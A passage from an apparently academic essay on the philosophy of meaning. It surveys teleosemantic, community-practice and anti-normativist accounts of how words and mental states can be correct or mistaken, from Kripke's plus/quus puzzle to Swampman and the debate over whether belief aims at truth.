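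Paul Pietroski invented a case that is more awkward for Millikan. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them detect red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill each dawn to see the red sky, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them means that there are no snorf around, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf and would happily run to a red flag in a crowd of them. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

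Papineau replies that if the kimu can use their colour vision for many purposes, such as finding apples, then his theory can also assign the content "red". If the state only ever makes them avoid snorf, the content "snorf-free" sounds less strange.

All three theories allow the frog to be wrong about something, so their disagreement does not show that selection provides no standard of error. It does suggest that the history of selection may be compatible with several standards, and that the choice among them depends on what one wants to explain. The content Neander assigns suits a scientist studying how the frog's eyes and brain process images, while the content Millikan assigns suits someone asking how snapping feeds frogs.

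Karl Bergman accepts some indeterminacy here. He compares it to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs.

### Quarters in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) uses a vending machine he calls the two-bitser to argue that functions are never more determinate than the purposes or selection behind them. When someone inserts a US quarter, the machine goes into a state he calls Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and that counts as an error.

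Now suppose the owners ship the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which also put it into Q. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so they are the correct cause of Q and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Müller and the teleosemanticists can agree so far, since the machine has only derived meaning and its owners' goals have changed. Dennett goes further and denies that organisms have a more original kind of meaning. He imagines a zoo without flies, where keepers feed frogs by launching food pellets past them. After some generations, all the frogs descend from frogs that lived on pellets. Snapping at pellets no longer seems to be a mistake, but it is hard to say when it stopped being one. Dennett thinks there is no hidden fact about this, just as there is none about the machine on its first morning in Panama.

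Teleosemanticists can accept that functions change gradually and that there may be no first pellet that a frog got right. The clear cases remain clear, just as some people are clearly children and others clearly adults, even though adulthood has no first moment. The zoo case also has different consequences for different teleosemantic theories. If the frog's state means "frog food", a nourishing pellet made it true from the start, and on Neander's theory the pellets never caused an error. The content has to change only if it is something like "fly".

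Teleosemanticists reject Dennett's comparison between organisms and machines such as the two-bitser, a coin detector in a vending machine. The two-bitser's function depends on people's intentions, which already have content. Selection has no intentions, so it can give a frog a function that doesn't depend on anyone's meaning. Papineau reserves "derived" representation for codes and other systems that people design, and argues that original representation needs a "blind" designer.

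### Swampman

The drawback of relying on history, Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, is that an organism's past affects what its thoughts are about now. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, particles in a swamp happen to form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" talks like Davidson and fools his friends. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so his parts have no selected functions and, on the standard theories, his words and thoughts mean nothing.

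Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman means nothing when he asks for water. If he cannot get water from one tap, he will try another, which looks like pursuing a goal and adjusting when he falls short. Someone who thinks he does mean something therefore has a reason to tie meaning to goals rather than to selection.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining functions without history. Bence Nanay says roughly that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, and Swampman's eyes would help him survive. Shea's theory makes the problem less severe. Both learning from feedback and contributing to survival can stabilise outcomes, so Swampman would start to acquire contents as he went on living.

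Millikan and Neander hold that meaning requires a history of selection, and they reject the intuition that Swampman means anything. They compare meaning to water. In 1700, people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water was impossible because water *is* H₂O. If meaning is a matter of selected functions, then a Swampman who means something is also impossible, even though he is easy to imagine. Neander adds that anything in nature as intricate as an eye has come from a design process, such as selection, so people naturally assume that Swampman's eyes have functions too.

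Swampman's experiences are harder to dismiss. Many philosophers think that Swampman, as an exact physical copy of Davidson, would have the same sensations. If it seems to him that something red is in front of him, that state appears to be about something. Dretske denies that Swampman would have the sensations, while Neander and Papineau think that an experience could occur without being about anything.

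Papineau also has a different reply. He offers teleosemantics as a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where every representing system has a history of selection. He concedes that if a swampman actually existed, teleosemantics would be false, but denies that a merely imaginary one matters. This reply is less secure than the one from Millikan and Neander. If meaning is a selected function, as water is H₂O, there can't be meaning without selection even in an imaginary case. Schulte objects on these grounds that accepting even the possibility of a meaningful swampman would mean giving up the reduction of meaning to selected function.

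Papineau compares representations to watches. Every actual watch has a designer, and nobody could work out how a watch functions without asking what its parts were for, so he sees no point in defining watches without mentioning a designer. But he admits that an investigator could, in principle, understand a representing system without knowing its history. Investigators may need a system's history to find out what it represents, even if that history isn't what makes it represent anything.

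### Does selection set a norm?

Selection explains why frogs have the eyes they have. Frogs whose eyes detected prey left more offspring, so such eyes became more common. It doesn't obviously follow that a particular frog's eyes *ought* to do what earlier eyes did, and a critic who accepts the whole history can still ask what makes that the standard.

Most teleosemanticists reply that they are only describing a history and never claimed an "ought". On this reading, "false" is also descriptive, and applies to a representation when the condition that explained its predecessors' success is absent. Haugeland's separate objection, that biological norms cannot distinguish misrepresentation from malfunction, would still need an answer.

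How the reply affects the argument for goals depends on what "norm" means in that argument. If a norm requires only a difference between performing a function and failing to perform it, then selection provides norms without goals, and the third premise is false. If there is a norm only when someone ought to do something, selection provides none, but then teleosemanticists can reject the second premise, because they think a signal can be false without anyone failing to do what they ought to. Müller could defend his argument only by showing that error requires the stronger kind of norm.

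*The normativity problem* attacks the reply itself, arguing that a history of selection does not determine functions precisely enough for misrepresentation. It claims that teleosemanticists make the functions precise by tacitly relying on human practices, especially citing people's beliefs and desires as reasons for their actions. Carolyn Price's defence of Millikan fits this description well. She argues that the kimu's state concerns snorf and not redness because avoiding snorf is a better *reason* to climb a hill than seeing red. Choosing between contents in this way means judging which one would make the animal's behaviour reasonable, a standard that selection did not supply.

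The charge is less convincing against Neander. She excludes "frog food" because frogs' eyes do not respond to nutritional value, which is a fact about frogs, not about good reasons. A critic can still ask why selection for a causal response should determine what the state is *about*. *The normativity problem* gives evolution a different role. On this view, natural selection produced creatures that hold one another to standards and give reasons for what they do, and only within those practices could thoughts be correct or incorrect.

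## Norms from shared practice

Some philosophers think that standards of correct use come from people correcting one another's words. On their view, the standard for a word belongs to the community that uses it, so it doesn't have to come from a single speaker's goals or evolutionary history. The best-known argument for this view, in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), begins with an addition that someone has never done before. Kripke offered it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

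### The sum of 68 and 57

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, states the problem for someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Suppose this is true of Jones. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5. The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic. He suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant a different function, *quus*:

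x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit both functions, since 12 + 10 comes to 22 either way. Some other fact about him must therefore make it true that he meant plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, this fact has to determine which function Jones meant and show why he ought to answer 125 now. The sceptic lets Jones have a perfect memory and look anywhere in his own mind. The sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about what Jones meant, rather than whether Jones can know it.

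The sceptic goes through about ten candidates, from mental images to calculators. Jones might say that he learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. But perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, which differs from counting only for large heaps. Any rule he cites to settle what he meant by "count" will need interpreting too.

The view that meaning plus consists in being disposed to give sums is more promising, since Jones would answer 125 if asked, but his dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them, so his dispositions also fit a function that matches addition for every pair he could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Nobody knows what he would say with a bigger brain and a longer life, and Kripke remarks that he might go insane. Adding the condition "provided he carried out his intention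 to add" assumes that he means addition, which is what is in dispute.

The dispositional view also leaves no room for systematic mistakes. Suppose someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Anyone would say that she adds badly, but if she means whatever function her answers fit, she is correctly calculating one less than the sum. This is an arithmetical version of the disjunction problem. Kripke thinks most objections to the dispositional view come down to the point that a disposition shows what someone *will* say, not what they *ought* to say. Whether correctness implies any "ought" is disputed.

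The sceptic can make the same argument about a history of selection. Whatever helped Jones's ancestors, or earned him praise at school, did so in a finite number of cases, and quus would have worked as well in all of them. A teleosemanticist could reply that plus explains those successes more simply. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function Jones means.

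### The grocer and Robinson Crusoe

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means plus. He asks instead when people may *say* that Jones means plus, and what use saying so has. They may say it if his answers agree with theirs often enough. In Kripke's example, a customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple with each. As long as such exchanges go smoothly, each may say that the other means five by "five". If one starts giving bizarre answers, the other may no longer say this. Kripke treats it as a brute fact that people agree in these responses.

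*Normativity and Community* holds that all rules, conventions and standards of correctness can exist only within communities. This generalises Wittgenstein's remark that where "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", there is no point in talking about "right". If a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth feels sure that "green" applies to something blue, nobody can disagree with him, and nothing else on his island counts against his judgement.

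Simon Blackburn replied that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its members' dispositions are finite too, so their agreement also fits a quus-like function, and whatever seems right to all of them is right. Crusoe could also check his present use against marks he made last year. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker added that a practice requires repetition over time but not several people. But Wright (1984) stresses that, for Wittgenstein himself, the private speaker and the community are in different predicaments.

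These objections are decisive against the view that the community supplies the fact that Jones lacks. Kripke rejects that view, and warns against defining the right answer as the one most people would give. He claims only that calling someone right or wrong makes sense where others can disagree. This claim is easier to defend, but it explains only how people come to judge answers and doesn't explain what makes an answer correct.

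John McDowell thinks the sceptic's regress from "plus" to "count" never begins. Turbanti (2012) explains in *Normativity and the Realist Stance in Semantics* that McDowell relies on Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation and which shows in what people do. But a parrot also does things without interpreting anything, so anyone who accepts this view has to explain how a speaker's unreflective use of words differs from the parrot's.

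### Sellars on patterns and rules

Wilfrid Sellars had offered an answer decades before Kripke's book. A child cannot begin to speak by obeying the rules of a language, because she would already have to understand the words that state them. But merely making regular noises is not speaking either. Sellars placed *pattern-governed behaviour* between the two. Under his 1974 definition, quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because training has strengthened the tendency to conform to it and weakened the tendency not to. The person trained need not intend to produce the pattern.

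Suppose adults praise a girl for saying "red" when she sees a tomato and correct her when she says it of a lime. She is not yet trying to follow a rule about "red", but she uses the word as she does because the adults know the rule and train her by it. To account for cases like this, Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to *do*, which only an agent who grasps them can obey, from rules about how things ought to *be*. A clock ought to show the right time, but it can't act, so its owner ought to wind it. At first the girl is rather like the clock, and the adults are like its owner. She becomes a full speaker when she can correct other people's words and her own.

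This sounds close to teleosemantics, since reinforcement is a kind of selection, but here the people doing the selecting already have a standard.

Sellars took a word's meaning to be its role in such a practice. To say that the German word "rot" means red is to say that it does the same job as "red". That job includes three kinds of move: from what prompts the word, such as the sight of a tomato, to the word itself; from the word to what follows from it, such as "coloured"; and from the word to what it leads people to do, such as stopping at a light. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are.

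The ability to give reasons matters as much as the training. A thermometer registers the temperature reliably but has no knowledge of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, someone who reports a red apple counts as knowing that it is there only if she knows that her report is good evidence for it. When we call a state knowledge, we place it in what Sellars called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

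### Keeping score

Robert Brandom turned this into a theory of content in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, a word's meaning depends on how people are *supposed* to use it, which is mainly a matter of what counts as a reason for what. He compares conversation to a game in which players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

Suppose Ann looks at her fuel gauge and says, "The tank is three-quarters full." She has taken on a *commitment*, which brings others with it, such as a commitment to the claim that there is fuel in the tank. It also prevents her from being entitled to say that the tank is empty. If someone challenges her, she has to give a reason. The gauge is a good one, so she has an *entitlement* to her claim, and a passenger may repeat it on her authority. Ben, a mechanic, knows that the float has jammed. On his scorecard Ann has the commitment, but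 he does not take it on himself, and once he tells her about the float she loses her entitlement. The content of her sentence is the difference that uttering it makes to the score.

The theory allows finer distinctions in meaning than a causal theory does. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, and pointing can't settle which, since nobody can point to one without the other. According to Turbanti, Brandom replies that speakers need a way to say that this gavagai is the same as that one. A rabbit's ear and its foot belong to the same rabbit but are different parts. If the speakers can draw this distinction, the linguist can find out which they mean. If they can't, "rabbit part" is a poor translation because it relies on a distinction they don't draw. Turbanti concedes that this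 does not refute Quine, who could define each word by the set of things it applies to. But nothing a frog does with its signal could separate "fly" from "frog food" in this way.

### When everyone is wrong

If correct use is the use that a community accepts, a whole community can never be wrong. John Haugeland considered this a fatal flaw in social accounts of objectivity. He accepted that greetings and dance steps work this way. If everybody bows on meeting, bowing is a proper greeting, and there is nothing further to be mistaken about. But a whole community could be wrong about whales, which would still be mammals even if everybody took them for fish.

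Brandom replies that Ben's scorecard distinguishes what Ann takes to be true from what Ben himself takes to be true, and Ben can apply the same distinction to any number of people. He can sensibly say, "Everyone at the garage thinks there is fuel in the tank, but there isn't." Agreement doesn't settle what is true, because any scorekeeper can make the distinction about the people who agree. This explains how people can *think* of a whole community as wrong, but it explains less about what makes the community wrong when nobody has noticed.

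Haugeland describes someone who sees a deer across a field, walks up to it and finds a cow. The two observations conflict only if that person insists that deer don't turn into cows, since otherwise the animal may have changed. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, which examines Haugeland's account, describes this as an interplay of *mundane* skills for recognising things, such as deer or rooks in chess, and *constitutive* skills for telling whether the results fit the standards for things of that kind. When most observations fit together and one does not, the others show that it is a mistake, however many people would have made it.

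The clash has this effect only on someone who cares about it. Someone who simply accepts that deer must sometimes become cows loses nothing by the clash and learns nothing from it. Haugeland therefore held that objective correctness requires *commitment*. When results conflict, someone must refuse to accept the conflict, and then either find the fault or, if every attempt fails, give up that way of understanding the world.

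*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that this protects the standards themselves from error. Suppose that all cats turned out to be robots. On Haugeland's account, the standard that cats are animals helps to determine what a cat is, so there would turn out to be no cats. It seems better to say that there are cats and people were wrong about them. The objection is a good one, but commitment is still needed, and it now has to extend to the standards too. Commitment also looks very much like a goal, since a committed person tries to make her findings fit together and adjusts what she does when they don't.

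### Butterflies, doorsteps and St Louis

Haugeland thought that biology could not supply objective correctness either. He imagined insect-eating birds that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, because most yellow ones are poisonous and most others are not. A healthy bird in good light rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland denied that the bird has mistaken it for a poisonous one. The bird's response can only "mean" whatever normally sets it off, which is yellow, and the butterfly *is* yellow. He concluded that without a malfunction, there are no biological grounds for saying that the bird got anything wrong.

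Toribio thinks this goes too far. The birds use yellow as a sign of poison, and the sign is right when it helps them feed safely. Here a healthy bird has missed a meal because of the sign, so it has misrepresented the butterfly without malfunctioning. Toribio then divides errors into three kinds, using the example of a man who falls on a flight of twelve steps. If he saw every step but fell because of arthritis, that is only a *malfunction*. If he fell because an optical illusion made him see ten steps, his eyes and brain were working as they should but still misrepresented the steps. This is *mindless misrepresentation*, and like the bird, he is not to blame for it.

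*Full-blooded misrepresentation* involves an error that someone should have avoided. Suppose Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis. He then asserts that St Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if he never went near the cities and the error never made him fail at a task. People can ask him for his reasons, and he can see for himself what is wrong with them.

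Toribio finds a parallel in criminal law. In a case from Sudan, Ngok Keir heard noises in a field that monkeys often raided, threw his spear and killed a woman. He had made a terrible mistake, but he was sane, so nothing had malfunctioned. The court acquitted him because his belief was reasonable. Toribio thinks biological theories can explain errors like Keir's but not errors like Joe's, and she calls explaining the second kind the hard problem of normativity.

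The classification helps teleosemantics by showing that falsehood does not depend on blame. The bird and the man on the steps both represent something falsely, and neither is answerable for it. Blame does not distinguish language from perception either. If Joe had copied a misprint from a reputable atlas, his belief would have had the same content and been just as false, but nobody could have blamed him. Joe differs from the bird and the man on the steps because it makes sense to ask him for reasons. A teleosemanticist might explain what Joe's belief is about by appeal to the simpler concepts it combines, as Papineau does for the thought about toothpicks, but would still have to explain what it is to answer for a belief.

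### Speaking without goals

A recorded voice at a railway station announces that the next train leaves from platform 4. The loudspeaker has no goals, but its words mean something and may be false. If a clerk meant to enter 5 but typed 4, the announcement is still about platform 4, because that is what "four" means in English. So a system with no goals can produce meaningful words if people use it within a practice. This meaning is derived, as with the fuel gauge, but the practice gives it a standard that no individual's intention can override.

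It is less clear that a system without goals could *take part* in a practice, and much of the dispute over chatbots is about whether they are more like the loudspeaker or the child learning "red". Rules can apply to people who do not care about them, as traffic laws apply to drivers who have never accepted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity, Alan Millar likewise holds that anyone who uses "green" to mean green joins a practice and takes on a commitment, whether or not she wants to communicate or tell the truth. But traffic laws do not apply to a landslide, even if it blocks the road. Millar also says that a properly committed speaker must be disposed to adjust. If she learns that she has been using "arcane" to mean ancient, she changes her usage. A system that keeps adjusting until it meets a standard has a goal, at least in the modest sense in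 which a thirsty animal has one.

Practices also seem to rest on goals. Kripke's customer wants apples and the grocer wants to sell them. David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that lasts because it serves "some sort of common purpose", so that past conformity gives people a reason to keep conforming. Pettit traces rule-following to joint action and to teaching and learning. These are hard to imagine among creatures without goals, which would have no reason, for example, to correct a child.

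A defender of practice can accept all this and still deny that goals set the standard. Chess clubs exist because people enjoy playing and winning, but those aims do not determine how a bishop moves. A liar aims to get others to believe something false, and what he says is still false when he succeeds. Müller's third premise then survives only in a weak form. There may be no norms in a world without goals, but the goals need not belong to the system whose words are right or wrong, and need not determine what its words mean.

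The customer's wish for apples raises a harder problem, because the wish is already about apples. If all content came from shared practice, nobody could have wanted anything in particular before there were practices, and it is hard to see how a practice could have begun. Sellars's later work suggests an answer. He came to accept that animals have representations and can move from "smoke here" to "fire nearby", although they lack words like "if" and "all" to state the general principle. The first speakers could then have had simple goals and biological content, to which practice added reasons and explicit rules. But this makes practice the source of only some meaning, and *The normativity problem* cannot accept it because the paper rejects biological content. On the paper's account, the first practices would have to arise among creatures that pursued goals without representing anything, which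 is how Müller describes protozoa.

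## Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Rival accounts use natural selection, self-maintenance or shared practice to explain the standard that makes some uses of a symbol right and others wrong. Anti-normativists think that meaning needs no such standard. They agree that a speaker can apply a word correctly or incorrectly, but deny that anything follows about how she ought to apply it. If they are right, the argument for goals fails because its second premise, that correct and incorrect use require norms, is false.

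### The simple argument

Paul Boghossian published the best-known argument for a connection in 1989. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity, call it the simple argument. It has a single step:

1. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

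To *apply* a word, in this sense, is to assert that it is true of something, so asking whether a door is green doesn't count as applying "green". The argument is attractive because it needs no theory of meaning and no assumption about what the speaker wants. If it worked, it would establish a non-instrumental norm, and any norm essential to meaning would have to be non-instrumental.

The conclusion is ambiguous because "ought" can apply to a larger or smaller part of the sentence. Suppose Rosa means green by "green" and is looking at a green door.

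- On the *narrow-scope* reading, the door's being green is enough to oblige her to call it green.
- On an *intermediate* reading, she ought to make her use of the word match the door's colour. She could call the door green, or she could paint it red and not call it green.
- On the *wide-scope* reading, the obligation also covers what she means. She could call the door green, repaint it, or stop meaning green by "green".

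The narrow reading fits the thought that a speaker can't escape a semantic obligation by repainting an object. But on this reading Rosa is also obliged to apply "green" to every green thing, and she couldn't do that even for the blades of grass in one park. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so they conclude that she has no such obligation.

Some normativists therefore prefer the wide reading, on which Rosa can fulfil the obligation by ceasing to mean green by "green". But everyone who means green by "green" leaves most green things unmentioned, so they would all be breaking the rule and could comply fully only by giving up the word's meaning, which is absurd.

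### From "ought" to "may"

Another repair weakens the rule, so that Rosa ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green. This no longer requires her to label the whole park, but it doesn't forbid anything either. If a tomato is red, it follows only that she has no obligation to call it green, not that it would be wrong to do so.

Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, defends a rule about what speakers *may* do. Rosa may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. The versions differ in what follows about particular things:

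| Rule for applying "green" | A green leaf | A red tomato |
|---|---|---|
| She ought to if and only if the thing is green | She ought to call it green | She has no obligation to call it green |
| She ought to only if the thing is green | Nothing follows | She has no obligation to call it green |
| She may if and only if the thing is green | She may call it green | She ought not to call it green |

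Whiting's version rules out the mistake without demanding the impossible. A permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so Rosa can have permission to label every green thing even though she will never label them all. The rule also fits the ordinary use of "correct". In *Should I Believe the Truth?*, Whiting points out that moving a rook horizontally is a correct move in chess, though the player may do better to move it vertically or leave it alone.

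Whiting holds that other considerations can outweigh the rule against misapplying a word. If the only way to save your children is to call a blue thing red, he says, you should do it, though the rule still counts against it. Anandi Hattiangadi, a leading critic of normativism, objects that an obligation of this kind should hold even when people have no interest in meeting it, as a promise does. She thinks no obligation remains if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether she speaks truly. Whiting replies that a speaker who misapplies a word in that situation still violates an obligation, though not a serious one.

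Normativists can therefore state a coherent rule. It remains to be seen whether the rule follows from the fact that "green" means green.

### Sorting without prescribing

Merriam-Webster lists "true or accurate" as one sense of "correct" and "proper or appropriate in a particular situation" as another. Anti-normativists think the simple argument starts with the first sense and ends with the second. Saying that "green" applies correctly to limes and incorrectly to tomatoes sorts uses of the word into true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* compare this to sorting objects into chairs and non-chairs. Nobody ought to do anything just because an object is a chair. If a caretaker has to clear the chairs from a hall, which objects are chairs affects what he ought to do, but the obligation comes from his job.

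Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, asks which semantic rule a speaker breaks when she mistakes a cow for a horse and says, "That's a horse." Her statement is false because she has misidentified the animal, but "horse" is the right word for expressing her belief that it is a horse.

If a speaker wants to speak truly, she ought to apply "horse" only to horses. But this "ought" depends on what she wants, like von Wright's advice to heat the hut if you want to make it habitable. As Wikforss notes, facts about the weather also help to determine whether someone ought to take a coat, but nobody concludes that the weather is normative. In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau (1999) follows the philosopher John Broome in suggesting that these conditional "oughts" can look unconditional because "you ought to do X" is often short for "you ought, if you want Y, to do X".

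Claudine Verheggen thinks the comparison with the weather fails. Rain makes no difference to someone who doesn't mind getting wet, but the meaning of "horse" makes a difference to anyone who wants to say something with the word, even a liar. Glüer and Wikforss doubt this, because someone may want to say something meaningful without caring whether it is correct, much as someone may go out without caring about the rain.

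Anti-normativists can accept that people ought to tell the truth whether they want to or not, and still deny that this duty comes from meaning. It may be a moral duty, or it may come from the rules for assertion, such as Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows. Wikforss adds that the rules for assertion don't always match truth, since a liar who has his facts wrong may say something true but insincere, and an honest witness may sincerely say something false.

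The anti-normativists' treatment of error matters most for the argument about goals. Many readers concluded from Kripke's book that dispositional theories can't explain mistakes because they leave out the "ought". Wikforss argues instead that those theories run into the disjunction problem when they treat every difference in use as a difference in meaning, so that a speaker who applies "horse" to a cow turns out to mean *horse or cow*. A theory can avoid this by claiming only the reverse, that every difference in *meaning* comes with some difference in use. Two speakers can then mean the same thing by "horse" even if one of them sometimes applies it to cows.

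The theorist must still say which differences in use matter, and Wikforss concedes that a purely naturalistic theory may not be able to. But that task is to explain what a word refers to, and it doesn't introduce an "ought". Jerry Fodor, whom Wikforss quotes, suspected that Kripke's worry about norms was "either a non-issue or just the reduction issue over again". The reduction issue is how to explain reference in terms that don't already involve meaning. Fred Dretske was also an anti-normativist, although he held that meaning requires the capacity to get things wrong, so someone can accept the first premise of the argument for goals and reject the second.

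### What makes a use correct

Normativists reply that "correct" doesn't behave like a word with two unrelated senses. Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, discusses an example of Whiting's in which Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and also correctly applied "red" to a red object. It seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice. A river bank and a savings bank, by contrast, can't be counted together as two banks, because "bank" has a different sense in each case.

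Liebesman describes a response that allows the inference. "Correct" may be a general term with more specific forms, as "coloured" covers both red and blue things. Sophie was correct both times, but only one of the forms has to involve a norm. To make this convincing, anti-normativists need a clear case of correctness that isn't normative. One candidate is the old-fashioned grammarian's claim that it is incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition. Most people who understand the claim feel no obligation to follow it. Whiting answers that the claim is false.

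A subtler reply separates correctness from the property that *makes* something correct. Gideon Rosen's example is a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata*. Playing certain notes in a certain order makes the performance correct, and one can describe those notes without normative words. But to call the performance correct is also to say that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct. Normativists say that, in the same way, truth may be what makes it correct to call a lime green, and truth need not be normative. The correctness would be a further, normative fact about that use of "green".

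Glüer and Wikforss respond that the distinction doesn't change how uses are sorted, since every true use is also correct in Rosen's sense and every false one is incorrect. Normativists therefore still have to show why a theory of meaning needs the extra notion. The musical example may even support their opponents. The score determines which notes belong to the sonata, but what a pianist ought to play depends on her aim. A jazz pianist who borrows a few bars and changes half the notes hasn't done anything wrong, because she wasn't trying to perform Beethoven's piece.

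Other normativists look for a kind of correctness that is independent of truth. Suppose that Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat and calls it a "vixen". His statement is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox and calls it a "vixen". Her statement is false, but she seems to understand the word. Hans-Johann Glock and Alan Millar use cases like these to argue that speakers ought to use words in accordance with their meanings. The cases show that misusing a word is different from saying something false. But Mike's use is a mistake only because he was trying to express his belief that the animal was a male cat, so the "ought" again seems to depend on an aim. And if he always used "vixen" for male cats, it would be natural to say that the word meant something different when he used it.

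Boghossian has moved some way towards the critics. According to the encyclopedia's notes, he wrote in 2003 that the normativity thesis for language had "no plausibility whatever". In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he takes a middle position. He accepts that correctness doesn't imply an "ought", since someone who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead people ought to give a wrong answer. But he still counts correctness as normative because calling something correct evaluates it against a standard. He says a false belief is defective even if, given misleading evidence, the person ought to have formed it.

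In this weaker sense, a norm is only a standard for judging a use as true or false. The second premise of the argument for goals is then safe, but the third becomes harder to defend, because it isn't clear why such a standard would require goals.

### Does belief aim at truth?

Allan Gibbard argues that people ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, and that this "ought" comes from the meaning of "nothing". Boghossian replies that the example is about believing, not about words. Hopes and desires can have the same contents as beliefs, but different norms apply to them, if any do, so the "ought" more plausibly comes from the attitude of belief than from the content.

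Many philosophers say that belief by its nature aims at truth. Someone can reasonably hope for a sunny weekend that never comes, but a belief that the weekend was sunny is mistaken if it rained. The obvious norm is that one ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, argue that no such norm can be right, because there are infinitely more truths than anyone can believe and some are too complicated to think. Greenberg (2018), in *Should I Believe All The Truths*, adds the problem of trivial truths, such as the length and colour of each hair on David Cameron's left arm, an example from Whiting.

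Bykvist and Hattiangadi also describe *blindspots*, propositions that can be true but that nobody can truly believe. One is:

It is raining, and nobody believes that it is raining.

Suppose it has just started to rain and everyone is asleep, so the proposition "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" is true. Under the proposed norm, a person ought to believe it, so she breaks the norm if she doesn't. But she also breaks the norm if she does, because somebody would then believe that it is raining, which would make the proposition false and mean that she ought not to believe it.

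Whiting again replaces "ought" with "may". People may believe something if and only if it is true, so they can ignore Cameron's arm. In the case of the rain, they can comply by not believing the blindspot. Whiting admits that a permission that disappears when anyone acts on it is fishy, and he suggests limiting the norm to propositions that people can believe truly. The repair is a little awkward, but it works. That leaves a prohibition on false belief, which is what most people had in mind.

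Another difficulty is how such a norm could guide anyone. To find out whether she may believe that it is raining, a person has to find out whether it *is* raining. By then she has already formed a belief, so the norm comes too late to guide her. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, thinks that normativists can answer this, because someone who wants to avoid false beliefs can follow more specific advice, such as consulting experts, before settling the question.

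Papineau himself objects that the norm doesn't exist. He agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but says the reasons are always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. A doctor has a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and a football fan has a personal interest in the fixture list. Papineau thinks you do nothing wrong by holding a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn, if you keep it to yourself and never act on it.

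Papineau also imagines John, who has untreatable cancer but feels well, assumes he is healthy and doesn't get tested. His false belief spares him distress and harms nobody. If there were a special duty to avoid false beliefs, one could ask how much distress would outweigh it, and Papineau finds no sensible way to answer. People would still call John's belief unjustified, which Papineau compares to calling a chess move the best one. The description is accurate even when a player has good reason to lose, but that player has no obligation to make the move.

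Some normativists answer that a state wouldn't be a belief at all if it weren't subject to a norm of truth. Papineau responds by imagining "schmelievers". Perception prompts their states, and the states guide their actions, just as beliefs do for us. The function of these states is to track the truth, but schmelievers have no general practice of requiring them to be true and no sensitivity to such a requirement. Perhaps only states like ours deserve the name "belief", but a schmeliever who takes a cow for a horse still seems to have got something wrong.

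This is a strong case against making error depend on a truth norm, but normativists don't have to accept its description of the schmelievers. Papineau assumes that selection can give their states content without any prescriptive norm. A philosopher who thinks content comes from rules would deny that the schmelievers' states are about horses.

A norm for belief also isn't automatically a norm for meaning. Boghossian (2003) argued that nobody could grasp the notion of content without grasping the notion of belief, so a norm essential to belief would carry over to content. Critics doubt that belief has this priority. There is evidence, for instance, that children acquire the concept of desire before that of belief. And if belief does have its own norm, that norm may explain why content *seems* normative when it isn't. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*,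 argue that a truth norm doesn't even explain the features of belief that led people to propose it.

### Regress or idleness

In the views discussed so far, norms are supposed to follow from meaning. A more ambitious view is that words and thoughts have their contents *because* people follow rules for using them. This view faces a dilemma that goes back to W. V. Quine.

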